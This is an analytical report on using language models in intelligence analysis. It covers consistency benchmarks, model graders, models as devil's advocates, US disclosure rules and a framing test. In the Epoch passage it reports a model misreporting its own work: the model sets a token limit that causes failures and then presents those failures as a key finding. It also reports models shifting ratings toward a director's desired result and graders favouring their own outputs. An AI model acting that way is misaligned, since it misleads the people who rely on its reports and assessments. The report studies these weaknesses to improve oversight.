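Most of the stable errors seem to have come from a tendency to answer "true". GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Its overall accuracy could have reached 80 percent only if at least 76 percent of the hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76 percent with perfect consistency. The paper's own correction for chance, which reduces the 80 percent to about 60, assumes that a guess is right half the time, so it makes the model look better than this comparison does.

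The two models also tended to fail on the same hypotheses, with a correlation of 0.77 between their scores in the two years. A model's successor may therefore provide less of a second opinion than it appears to. Both models did worst on claims that an effect depends on another condition. GPT-5 mini averaged 7.35 right answers out of ten on these claims, compared with 9.29 on claims that one thing leads to another through an intermediate step. Intelligence questions are often conditional, such as whether a government would attack if it lost an ally's support.

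This test can show only so much about analysis, because the model saw the hypothesis without the data, which an analyst using ACH would supply, and because a published finding isn't always correct. The test does show that agreement across runs can come from a fixed tendency to answer one way. A tendency to say yes would matter in an ACH matrix, which records whether each item is consistent with a hypothesis.

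### Consistency in the strongest models

Newer models are much more accurate, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent they are on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that use the same skill with different details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

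The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. Some of the drop occurs because small error rates compound. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time on each cell of a ten-cell ACH matrix, like the one for the three brigades, would get the whole matrix right only 74 percent of the time.

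The results also show how much rerunning a question would reveal:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right on all 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

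GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, often got a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so a second run would expose many of its errors. GPT-6.2 Astra made few errors but repeated almost all of them on every run, and three more tries raised its success rate by only 0.1 points. Disagreement between runs is therefore useful for detecting a weak model's errors but misses most of those made by the best model in the test. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs.

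Using a different model helps only in part. In families where at least three models had failures, an average of 61 percent of the failed runs were on a single question. The figure would have been 43 percent if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although reviewers had checked that it was clear. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed a changed detail. A similar error in intelligence work would be to treat a new mobilization as a repeat of last year's exercise, and several models trained on the same histories could all make it.

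Most of these failures have little to do with reading reports. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception, and on text-only question families, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strict measure. They also count refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. Individual volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. But these questions have clear answers that anyone can check, and there is usually no such answer for a mark in an ACH matrix. If models can repeat an error six times on questions like these, an agency shouldn't treat six matching marks as confirmation.

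*Jagged competencies* tested the consistency of ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral by giving them the same prompts and data over fifteen weeks. It found that their reliability differed significantly, so results for one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Model-written assessments and the tradecraft standards

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit, asks how to verify that a model's summaries meet ICD 203. The unit notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources. It adds that a human analyst who behaved that way would not be trusted.

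John Borek and Seth Marcotte tried to answer part of this question by applying the ODNI rating scale to assessments written by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot and comparing the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire, where Borek teaches and Marcotte studied, the models did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and implications, and clear and logical argument. They struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. The university's announcement includes no scores, so readers can't tell from it how large these differences were or whether the models did better or worse than the analysts overall.

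The pattern makes sense because a reviewer can see from the page whether a report discusses alternatives and argues clearly, but has to know something about the sources to judge whether the report describes them properly. The models were therefore weakest on the standards that protect readers from unsupported claims and strongest on those that make a report persuasive. An average of the nine standards would hide this, because a high mark for argument can offset a low mark for sourcing. A well-argued report that presents the director's assumption as a fact could still get a respectable score.

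The good result on alternatives also needs careful interpretation. The Melbourne raters found that the scale rewarded the presence of a feature more than its quality, and a language model can easily produce a section headed "Alternatives" with three plausible entries. The scale can't measure whether those entries include the true explanation, which is a question of validity.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of the same weakness in stronger models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgment.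 In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Its numbers could still have been reproducible, since anyone who used the same limit would probably have seen similar failures.

### Models as graders

If one human reviewer is unreliable and three are expensive, a model is an obvious substitute. The CIA already plans to have AI assistants check drafts against its tradecraft standards. A model grader can apply the same scale to every report. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that model graders are more self-consistent than human experts in a matched comparison. Anand analyzed 350,000 scores that models gave to other AI systems' answers, and worked out how many graders and questions a reliable comparison needs.

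Applied to an agency choosing between drafting tools, the calculation separates four sources of error. A tool may happen to suit particular questions, a grader may favor a particular tool, a grader may favor a tool on particular questions, and the score may vary from run to run. With q questions, g graders and r runs, these shrink at different rates:

error variance = (tool × question) ÷ q + (tool × grader) ÷ g + (tool × question × grader) ÷ (q × g) + run ÷ (q × g × r)

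Extra runs reduce only the last term. Extra questions reduce every term except the second, so a single grader's bias toward one tool remains no matter how many reports it grades. If the real variance between tools is 6 and the tool-by-grader variance is 4, one grader's reliability cannot exceed 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.60. With enough questions, two graders could reach 0.75 and three could reach 0.82.

Anand also measured a limit of 0.60 on MT-Bench, a well-known set of test questions, with a panel of nine models that deliberately included a weak one and an outdated one. With six current models, the limit was 0.798. It was above 0.9 on two of the other three question sets, so a single good grader is sometimes enough. Small differences are still hard to trust, because the smallest difference the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement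 Anand found in published papers was 0.28.

In a test with five open models, graders from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family. Mixing families didn't reduce the number of graders needed for a reliable score, but the result means that three versions of one company's model are less independent than they look. Asking graders which of two answers is better, rather than how good each one is, raised the limit for a single grader to 0.986. It also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Graders should see each pair in both orders to account for this.

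Anand's project also showed that stored answers can be mistaken for consistency. The service that passed the prompts to the models saved earlier answers and returned them for repeated prompts, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeated scores were exact copies. An agency that tested a grader through such a service would conclude that the grader almost always gave the same score.

All of this concerns agreement between graders. When a model also wrote the draft, a model grader may prefer it for reasons other than quality. *AI Research Briefs* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, now long out of date, chose model-written product descriptions over human ones in 87 to 88 percent of cases, and model-written scientific abstracts in 77 percent. These figures don't prove bias on their own, because the model-written texts may have been better. A stronger test needs an independent measure of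 quality, such as the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard in a newer round of tests. A model grader that passed their work would be wrong, though not necessarily because it preferred its own output.

Researchers have suggested a way to isolate a grader's preference for its own answers. They take questions the grader answered wrongly, replace its answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and measure how much the grader's preference changes. If the grader favors both wrong answers about equally, the cause is probably uncertainty about the question. If it favors its own more, it has a real preference for its own answers.

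For intelligence reports, the cause may not matter much. A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* pointed out that a model grading an answer is in effect answering the question again and comparing the results. Its second answer will usually resemble its first. In the brigades example, a model that had reasoned its way to a mistaken neutral rating for the leave rosters would probably find that rating reasonable on review. If 20 percent of drafts contained such an error, a reviewer who independently missed one in five of them would let the error through in 4 percent of all drafts, while a reviewer who shared the misconception and missed nine in ten would let it through in 18 percent.

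Some evaluators still rely on people. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare every piece of work by AI agents with a paid professional's version. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the causes of the models' failures, but they call the resulting shares approximate because it was also one of the models under test. When they repeated the classification with Gemini 4 Carbon, the two models' labels matched for 84 percent of the failures. That is good reliability, but they only spot-checked the labels by hand.

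An agency that wants to use a model as a grader can compare its grades with those of human reviewers. Matching the level of agreement between individual reviewers is a low standard, because single-rater reliability is only 0.37. A better target is the average grade from three or more reviewers who have not seen the model's grades. That average still reflects the faults of the rating scale, so the agency also needs to test the model on reports with known defects. It could take sound reports, misstate the reliability of a source in some and present an assumption as a fact in others, then count how many of these changes the model catches. If its grades stay the same, they are consistent but don't measure tradecraft.

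## Whether a model can act as an effective red team

An agency that doesn't trust a model to grade an assessment can still use one to argue against the assessment. For decades, psychologists have studied human groups in which someone is assigned to object, and their results suggest what a model would have to do better than a person in that role.

### Assigned and sincere objections

An assigned critic seems to be better than none. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Joseph Valacich and Charles Schwenk report that groups performed better with devil's advocacy than with expert advice that nobody challenged. They report the same for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also puts forward a rival proposal.

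Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Nemeth describes the first experiment, begun in 1998, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed an injury claim by computer. Each favored a low award, and each was responding to scripted messages rather than to the others. In some groups, the script had everyone agree. In others, one member argued for a high award, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had requested a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same either way.

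Afterward, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the claim. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their own position, as if the objection had prompted them to defend it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested three kinds of devil's advocate. One kept their real opinion hidden, one was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one was known to agree with it. A sincere dissenter led groups to think of more and better solutions to a management problem than any of the three did. Arguing on request was therefore less effective even when the group knew the advocate believed the argument.

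These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether groups reached the right answer. They are compatible with Schwenk's finding because an assigned critic could improve a decision and still help less than a sincere one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), which studied 201 employees and managers, supports that reading. Groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to look only for supporting information, and their disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. Confidence explained part of the effect.

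Assigned critics may fail because they argue badly. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, points out that they have little to gain from pressing hard, so the exercise can become a formality. But weak arguments can't explain Nemeth's results, because the scripts were the same. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently, since nobody can persuade a role-player to change position. A language model may argue better than an assigned critic, but people may still treat it as a role-player because they know that someone instructed it to object.

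### How a failed objection raises confidence

A group that has answered an objection can say that its judgment survived a test. How much confidence this justifies depends on how good the critic is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team is 70 percent sure the three brigades on the border are there for an exercise. A good critic would find a serious flaw in 80 percent of wrong judgments and, by mistake, in 20 percent of right ones. If this critic finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the team's judgment a probability of:

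(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

A perfunctory critic might find a flaw in 20 percent of judgments, whether they are right or wrong. If this critic finds nothing, the team should stay at 70 percent confidence, because the critic is equally likely to find nothing in a right judgment and a wrong one. If the team mistakes the perfunctory critic for the good one, it will raise its confidence by 20 points without any new evidence.

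Language models also create the opposite risk. A model told to object can usually write a plausible objection to any judgment, so the objection alone is not evidence that the judgment is wrong. The team has to check what the objection claims.

### Language models as devil's advocates

No published experiment appears to have used a model to red-team real intelligence assessments. The closest evidence comes from groups of volunteers making other kinds of decisions.

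*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. The 350 participants worked in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from another AI system, which the researchers had deliberately trained on a biased sample. GPT-3.5 argued against that prediction in some groups and against the group's majority view in others. It either asked three questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

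Groups with an advocate were significantly more accurate than groups without one only when GPT-3.5 took part throughout and argued against the other system's prediction (p = 0.047). Arguing against the group's majority had no significant effect. The direct comparison between the two targets fell just short of significance (p = 0.064), so the experiment suggests that the target matters but doesn't establish it.

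The gain came mainly from defendants like those in the other system's training data, not from the group that system misjudged most. GPT-3.5 had the system's predictions but no information about how the researchers had trained the system. Participants in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' information. An agency that judged its red team by asking analysts whether the exercise went well could therefore abandon the version that works.

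Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a larger effect with GPT-5. They had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts the others lacked, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool its information. The 9/11 Commission described a similar failure to pool information, in which several agencies held clues to the plot and none put them together.

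GPT-5 was not given the facts about the candidates or the correct choice. Whenever someone posted a message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate if the group was agreeing too fast. It responded only if the highest score was above 70. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with the model and 32.6 percent of those without it.

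This is encouraging, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy, because nearly all the participants also received summaries. The groups with the model were also far more likely to vote unanimously, which the measure of success required. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping people agree, which isn't a red team's job. The members also started with different favorites, so an intelligence team that shares one wrong view would be a harder test, especially if nobody on it holds the missing fact.

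Differences in rank add another difficulty. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who preferred a different option. In one version, a model posted a counterargument every eight messages, usually as a question. Juniors were more satisfied with these discussions, but across the experiment about 80 percent of decisions matched the seniors' preference. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

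In another version, the junior could privately send the model an objection, which the model reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then felt less safe and more marginalized than they did with no AI, and many said the group had overlooked their points. The tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors may have been right to keep their positions. An agency that passes a junior analyst's doubts through a model may make them easier to dismiss.

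A challenge can also change an analyst's mind without improving the analyst's judgment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), arguments from a model reversed some people's answers to moral dilemmas that have no objectively correct solution. Reversals were more common when people had little confidence in their answer and found the question hard. Analysts working on a close ACH question are often in that position, so a persuasive model could move them away from a correct judgment as well as toward one.

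### Whether models look for disconfirming evidence

A red team also has to look for facts that would overturn a judgment. Longer reasoning did not produce this habit in the number-rule game that Jhaveri and colleagues gave to eleven models. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found the rule more often, in 41 percent of games instead of 33 percent, but it tried less often to disprove its own guess. It proposed 0.14 contradicting tests for every test that fit the guess, down from 0.50.

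Instructions to try opposites helped the reasoning models, but someone has to remember to include them. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to train the habit into Qwen3 models. They had the models play the game with the instruction, collected 72,000 of the resulting test turns, and trained the models to produce similar tests without it. The trained models did about as well as the originals did with the instruction.

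Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. The trained models got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, though the instruction still helped more. When told that a math answer was wrong and asked to try again, the smaller model eventually solved 60 percent of the problems in a competition set, up from 33 percent before training. The larger model's improvement was not statistically significant.

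*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses categories instead of numbers. A model sees three items, such as three vertebrates, and must discover the hidden category, "animal". It proposes further sets of three and learns whether each set fits. Since the first items come from a narrow part of the category, the model's early guesses are usually too narrow, and only an example from outside the guess can reveal this.

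Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest share of tests that conclusively refuted the hypothesis it held at the time, at 59.2 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for Llama-4-Maverick. Models that mostly proposed examples fitting their hypothesis refuted it less often and found fewer of the hidden categories.

Refuting hypotheses was not enough for success, however. GPT-5.2-Chat found the most categories, 75 percent, although only 49.5 percent of its tests refuted its hypothesis. In the games they lost, the stronger models nearly always tried at least one irrelevant idea, such as that all the words began with the same letter. A red team can fail similarly by replacing the analysts' explanation with a worse one. Neither benchmark included today's leading models, which may do better.

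Looking outside the hypothesis isn't always the right strategy either. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that the best test depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose an analyst believes that a country launches test missiles after its rivals hold naval exercises, and never otherwise. The analyst can check the guess against the record of another naval exercise or against the record of an army exercise. In this invented case, the useful check depends on what really prompts the launches:

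| What prompts a launch | Checking a naval exercise | Checking an army exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Any exercise | Can't refute the guess | Refutes it |
| Only naval exercises with an aircraft carrier | Refutes it if there was no carrier | Can't refute it |
| Any exercise near the coast | Refutes it if the exercise was far from the coast | Refutes it if the exercise was near the coast |
| Only army exercises | Refutes it | Refutes it |

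If any exercise prompts a launch, the analyst's guess is too narrow, and studying more naval exercises will only make it look stronger. If only exercises with a carrier prompt one, the guess is too broad, and a red team that always looked outside the hypothesis would study army exercises and never discover the mistake. Since nobody knows in advance which situation applies, a red team should check cases both inside and outside the hypothesis. Both benchmarks mostly test cases where the guess is too narrow, so a high score on them reflects only part of what a red team needs to do.

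### One model or several

Asking a model to critique its own assessment in the same conversation is probably the worst option, though it is the easiest. The model's instructions and earlier reasoning are still in the conversation and influence its review. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review in the same session was not clearly better than the first (p = 0.11). A new session of the same model that received only the finished product did better than the repeated review, so this remedy doesn't require a second model.

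A different model may be a more independent critic. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on reasoning about sound recordings, found that some of the strongest critics were worse at catching errors in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning. They apparently repeated the same faulty assumptions when checking their own work.

But different models also make many of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the errors were random, the figure would be about 33 percent. The larger and more accurate models shared more errors, so an agency that pairs the two best models may get less independence than it expects. A second review by the same model may still raise new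 objections, since *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured an overlap of 52.2 percent between the findings of two such reviews.

### What the critic knows about the director's view

A critic has to know the judgment to attack it, but knowing it may also influence the critic. Telling the critic to be tougher on the director does not reliably solve this, because such prompts also tend to make models less responsive to good evidence.

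Working in two stages would probably help more. The critic first receives the question and the file of reports, without the assessment, and lists plausible hypotheses and the evidence that would distinguish between them. It then receives the assessment and compares it with the list. The director's conclusion can't have shaped a hypothesis that is on the list but missing from the assessment, although the wording of the question may have.

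The critic needs the sources and their known weaknesses from the start, because it can't challenge a claim about a source without knowing how the agency obtained the report. Similarly, GPT-3.5 couldn't base its objections on training data it had no information about. The director's opinion of the answer can wait until the second stage.

### Who chooses the target

Chiang and colleagues decided what the advocate in their experiment would attack. In an agency, the director would normally decide, and the obvious target is the conclusion. Attacking the conclusion can leave everything that came before it unchallenged.

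In the brigades matrix, ACH pointed to an exercise rather than an attack. A critic told to challenge that conclusion will argue for an attack, because the matrix has no third hypothesis. But the government might be moving troops to frighten its neighbor during negotiations, with no plan to invade.

A government that only wanted to look threatening would not need to call up reservists, supply the brigades for more than five days or cancel officers' leave. It would want the neighbor to notice the fresh blood at the field hospitals and the bridging units by the river. None of the five items counts against a show of force, so ACH would rank it first. A hypothesis that fits everything deserves some suspicion, but the director should at least have seen this one, which would not have come up in a debate between attack and exercise.

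| Target | Possible objection in the brigades case | What the critic still takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | An attack is likelier than an exercise | The ratings, the hypotheses and the question |
| The ratings | Unchanged leave rosters would fit a surprise attack | The hypotheses and the question |
| The list of hypotheses | The troops may be there to intimidate | The question |
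| The question | Whether the brigades could attack at short notice may matter more than what they plan now | The director's choice of subject |

An agency could require the critic to cover all four targets, starting with the question. The director could not then limit the challenge to the conclusion, and the critic would raise any objections to the hypotheses before anyone had spent time on the ratings.

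### The case for a machine critic

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people who play devil's advocate often struggle to argue for something they don't believe. They may also worry about how colleagues will treat them afterward, whereas a model has no career to protect. A model can also critique a draft at any hour, and the twentieth as thoroughly as the first. Before the 1973 war, the CIA's specialists agreed to raise the alarm at a certain sign but then kept postponing the alarm. A model could check every day whether the agreed sign had appeared and prompt analysts to explain why nobody had acted.

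The same qualities make a model's objections easy to ignore. Nemeth argues that a sincere dissenter's courage and persistence make others consider that they may be wrong, but nobody risks anything when a model objects. Models can also be poor at persisting. In the Army War College's oral exams, they tended to give up their positions under questioning. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated an argument until the group stopped listening, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

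How much this matters depends on the objection. If a model finds an overlooked report, a missing hypothesis or a warning sign that has already appeared, the director can check it, so it doesn't matter who raised it. But whether unchanged leave rosters should count against an attack is a matter of judgment, and the director may give more weight to a colleague who believes their answer and will keep defending it.

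A model can still help a human dissenter. One junior in the experiment by Lee and colleagues felt less alone because the model was also disagreeing with the seniors. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. An agency could also use a model to search its files for analysts who have written against the prevailing judgment, and then invite them to argue the case themselves.

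## Whether disclosure rules and framing tests can expose the problem

A colleague who wants to challenge a model's assessment needs to know what the director told the model. US rules already require agencies to disclose some of this. But a record of the prompt can't show whether the prompt changed the result, so an agency would also have to rerun the analysis with different prompts.

### What US rules require

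ICD 203 never mentions AI, though several of its nine standards apply to a model's work. A product should identify the methods behind its judgments, and having a model rate the evidence is a method. It should also explain how much its judgments depend on assumptions, which ODNI defines as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument." A director's remark that an attack looks imminent fits that definition once it is in the prompt. If the conclusion depends on the remark, the analyst should disclose the remark and explain what would follow if it were wrong. But the analyst may not know that the remark made a difference, because a finished matrix doesn't show its effect.

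The most specific rules on AI are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI issued on December 2, 2024. It tells analysts how to cite public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence. The 2017 version didn't mention AI, according to a practitioner's guide by Pangea Research. Analysts must now cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. The guide notes that a model's summary can change with the model version, the wording of the prompt and any standing instructions. If a rapidly changing source helped shape the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. A chatbot whose answers vary from run to run arguably counts as a rapidly changing source.

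Pangea Research compares citing a model to describing a human source, with the model's accuracy rate as the measure of its reliability. That comparison works less well for framing, because in *Intelligence Without Integrity* the most accurate models were often the ones that shifted most toward a desired result. Citing a good accuracy rate could therefore reassure readers about a model that had shifted its answer toward the result the director wanted.

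Another limit is that the standard may not cover a model's ratings of classified reports, because its subject is public and commercial information. It does apply to all-source analysis as well as to open-source reporting, Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer, told Federal News Network.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued as Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), governs how the agencies use AI. Its one-sentence provision on analytic bias refers to ICD 203 and its implementing guidance. ICD 203 directs analysts to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias" and to be alert to the influence of existing judgments, but it includes no method for checking whether a model has adopted the director's view.

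Other parts of ICD 505 are more useful. Agencies must be able to audit their AI systems and must keep inputs and outputs, which would naturally include prompts, traceable as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject a model's findings, and they remain responsible for the analysis. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. This requirement clearly covers a matrix filled in by a model, but it is less clear whether it applies when the model only suggested how to word the hypotheses, although the wording could decide the result. Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses lawfully and has not modified.

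### Changes up to December 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), a Biden administration document, and its "associated guidance." ICD 505 requires agencies to follow NSM-25's risk practices and to assess the impact of their AI systems in line with it. The new memorandum doesn't name ICD 505, which is also based on statutes and an older executive order. ICD 505 therefore probably remains in force, but parts of it now depend on a rescinded document.

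The memorandum called for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days. Agencies must then update their own rules. Both deadlines had passed by the end of October, but ODNI does not appear to have published new versions of ICD 203, ICD 505 or ICS 206-01 since the memorandum.

It is also unclear who would enforce the existing rules. ICD 505 assigns much of the work to a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. In July, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that no statute establishes the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The House bill would establish the post. The law already gives such an officer duties, including setting standards for testing models, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

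The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would go further by writing the standards of ICD 203 into law and ordering a review of how agencies label information that AI has generated or modified. The bill would require labels on AI outputs used in lethal targeting, but only the review for other analysis.

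The bill before Congress would also add a section to most all-source products explaining how the analysts handled sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgments. An agency could use that section to report what a model did. But the bill exempts products shorter than 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief, so some of the most influential judgments would come without the explanation. Neither the bill's standards nor those in ICD 203 mention AI.

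### Proposals for new tradecraft

Some skeptics argue that models shape the question before anyone has a conclusion to check. They propose that agencies separate the model's contributions from the analyst's and describe the prompts; strengthen requirements for dissent and structured techniques; use several models alongside human judgment; train analysts in the weaknesses of AI; and keep audit logs so that reviewers can trace mistakes. Supporters also see a need for standards, and the Cipher Brief essay that favored machine-run competing hypotheses recommends them for prompts and the choice of model.

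In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) proposes adding a passage to ICD 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center.

McMahon also says that for its users to meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives, an AI tool would have to cite its sources so that the analyst could recreate its findings, and keep facts separate from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team saw a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those actions before calling the driving evasive. This separation would help with ACH, where a loaded description of an item of evidence can determine its rating in advance.

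Requiring analysts to explain their reasoning is weaker protection than it seems, because being able to defend a rating after seeing it doesn't show that the analyst would have chosen it. In the brigades example, an analyst could defend the model's neutral rating of the leave rosters sincerely and well without having thought of it independently.

McMahon doubts that analysts could reliably declare their use of AI, because they may not know which findings passed through an AI system during search and processing. The proposed passage therefore covers only judgments and assessments. McMahon also recommends a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a future failure and work out its causes. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and a second would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure.

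In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes as William Martin says that policymakers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to intelligence services because they can't watch a foreign government's deliberations or an enemy's missiles for themselves. An analyst who gives the ratings to a model passes on part of that task. The prompt sets the terms for the model's work, so policymakers who don't know those terms can't tell what kind of analysis they have received. This is a good argument for disclosure, although it doesn't establish how much disclosure would help.

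*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, focuses on the design of a platform that automatically monitors posts on X and uses them to analyze geopolitical events. The design affected the results, which were weak when the material was adversarial and when the platform had to produce analysis. A useful record would therefore cover the whole system, including the prompt and how the platform searched for and selected posts.

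### What a prompt record can't show

In the brigades case, a prompt record would show that the director wrote that an attack looked imminent. A reviewer could then examine the ratings of the reservists and the leave rosters more critically. Without the record, the reviewer would have no particular reason to do so. Other questions need a fuller record, and some can't be answered from records alone.

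| Reviewer's question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the director state an expectation? | The prompt |
| Did the model read the director's memo from last month? | A list of the documents it retrieved |
| Did someone discard less welcome results? | A log of every run |
| Did the analyst overrule the model? | The model's original ratings, kept beside the final ones |
| Would another prompt have changed the ratings? | New runs with other prompts |
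| Is there a hypothesis that nobody considered? | A fresh look at the question |

A reviewer can't answer the last two questions from any log. The record of the brigades analysis would include an attack and an exercise but not a show of force, because the director supplied only the first two hypotheses. The reviewer would be working from the same two.

Reading the prompt also doesn't tell a reviewer how much to correct for it. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, moderate flattery misled even some users who knew how the chatbot worked. Similarly, a reviewer who sees "attack looks imminent" in a prompt can't tell whether those words changed the probability by 30 points or not at all, and a reviewer who assumes the worst may discard a sound analysis.

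### A framing test, step by step

A framing test measures that effect. The analyst keeps the evidence fixed, changes only the expectation in the prompt and sees how far the results move:

1. **Fix the materials.** Write down the question, the hypotheses and the exact wording of each item of evidence. Choose the model version and settings, and don't change any of this during the test.
2. **Decide what would count as a problem.** This could be a shift of more than 10 percentage points, or a change in the ICD 203 phrase that describes the likelihood. Deciding afterward makes it too easy to excuse a large shift.
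3. **Write the prompts.** Make one version that favors each hypothesis and one that favors none. The versions should differ by a single sentence of about the same length and strength, such as "The team expects an attack" and "The team expects an exercise."
4. **Run each version several times.** Start a new session for each run, and make sure that the software isn't returning stored answers. Vary the order of the hypotheses in the same way for every version.
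5. **Compare the ratings.** For each item, calculate how far the average rating moved between versions.
6. **Compare the conclusions.** Report the probability under each version, together with the normal variation between runs of the same version.

The team's expectation, stated in step 3, can be real evidence. The prompt can rule this out by adding that the team formed its view from the same five reports, so the correct shift is zero. But the extra sentence may also make the model less susceptible to the framing, so it makes sense to run the test with and without it.

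The table shows invented results for the brigades, with ten runs of each version. The numbers are likelihood ratios comparing an attack with an exercise, averaged on a logarithmic scale so they can be multiplied. The last column divides the ratio under the attack prompt by the ratio under the exercise prompt.

| Evidence | Prompt favors attack | Neutral prompt | Prompt favors exercise | Effect of framing |
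|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1. No call-up of reservists | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| E2. Supplies for five days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| E3. Leave unchanged | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| E4. Fresh blood delivered | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
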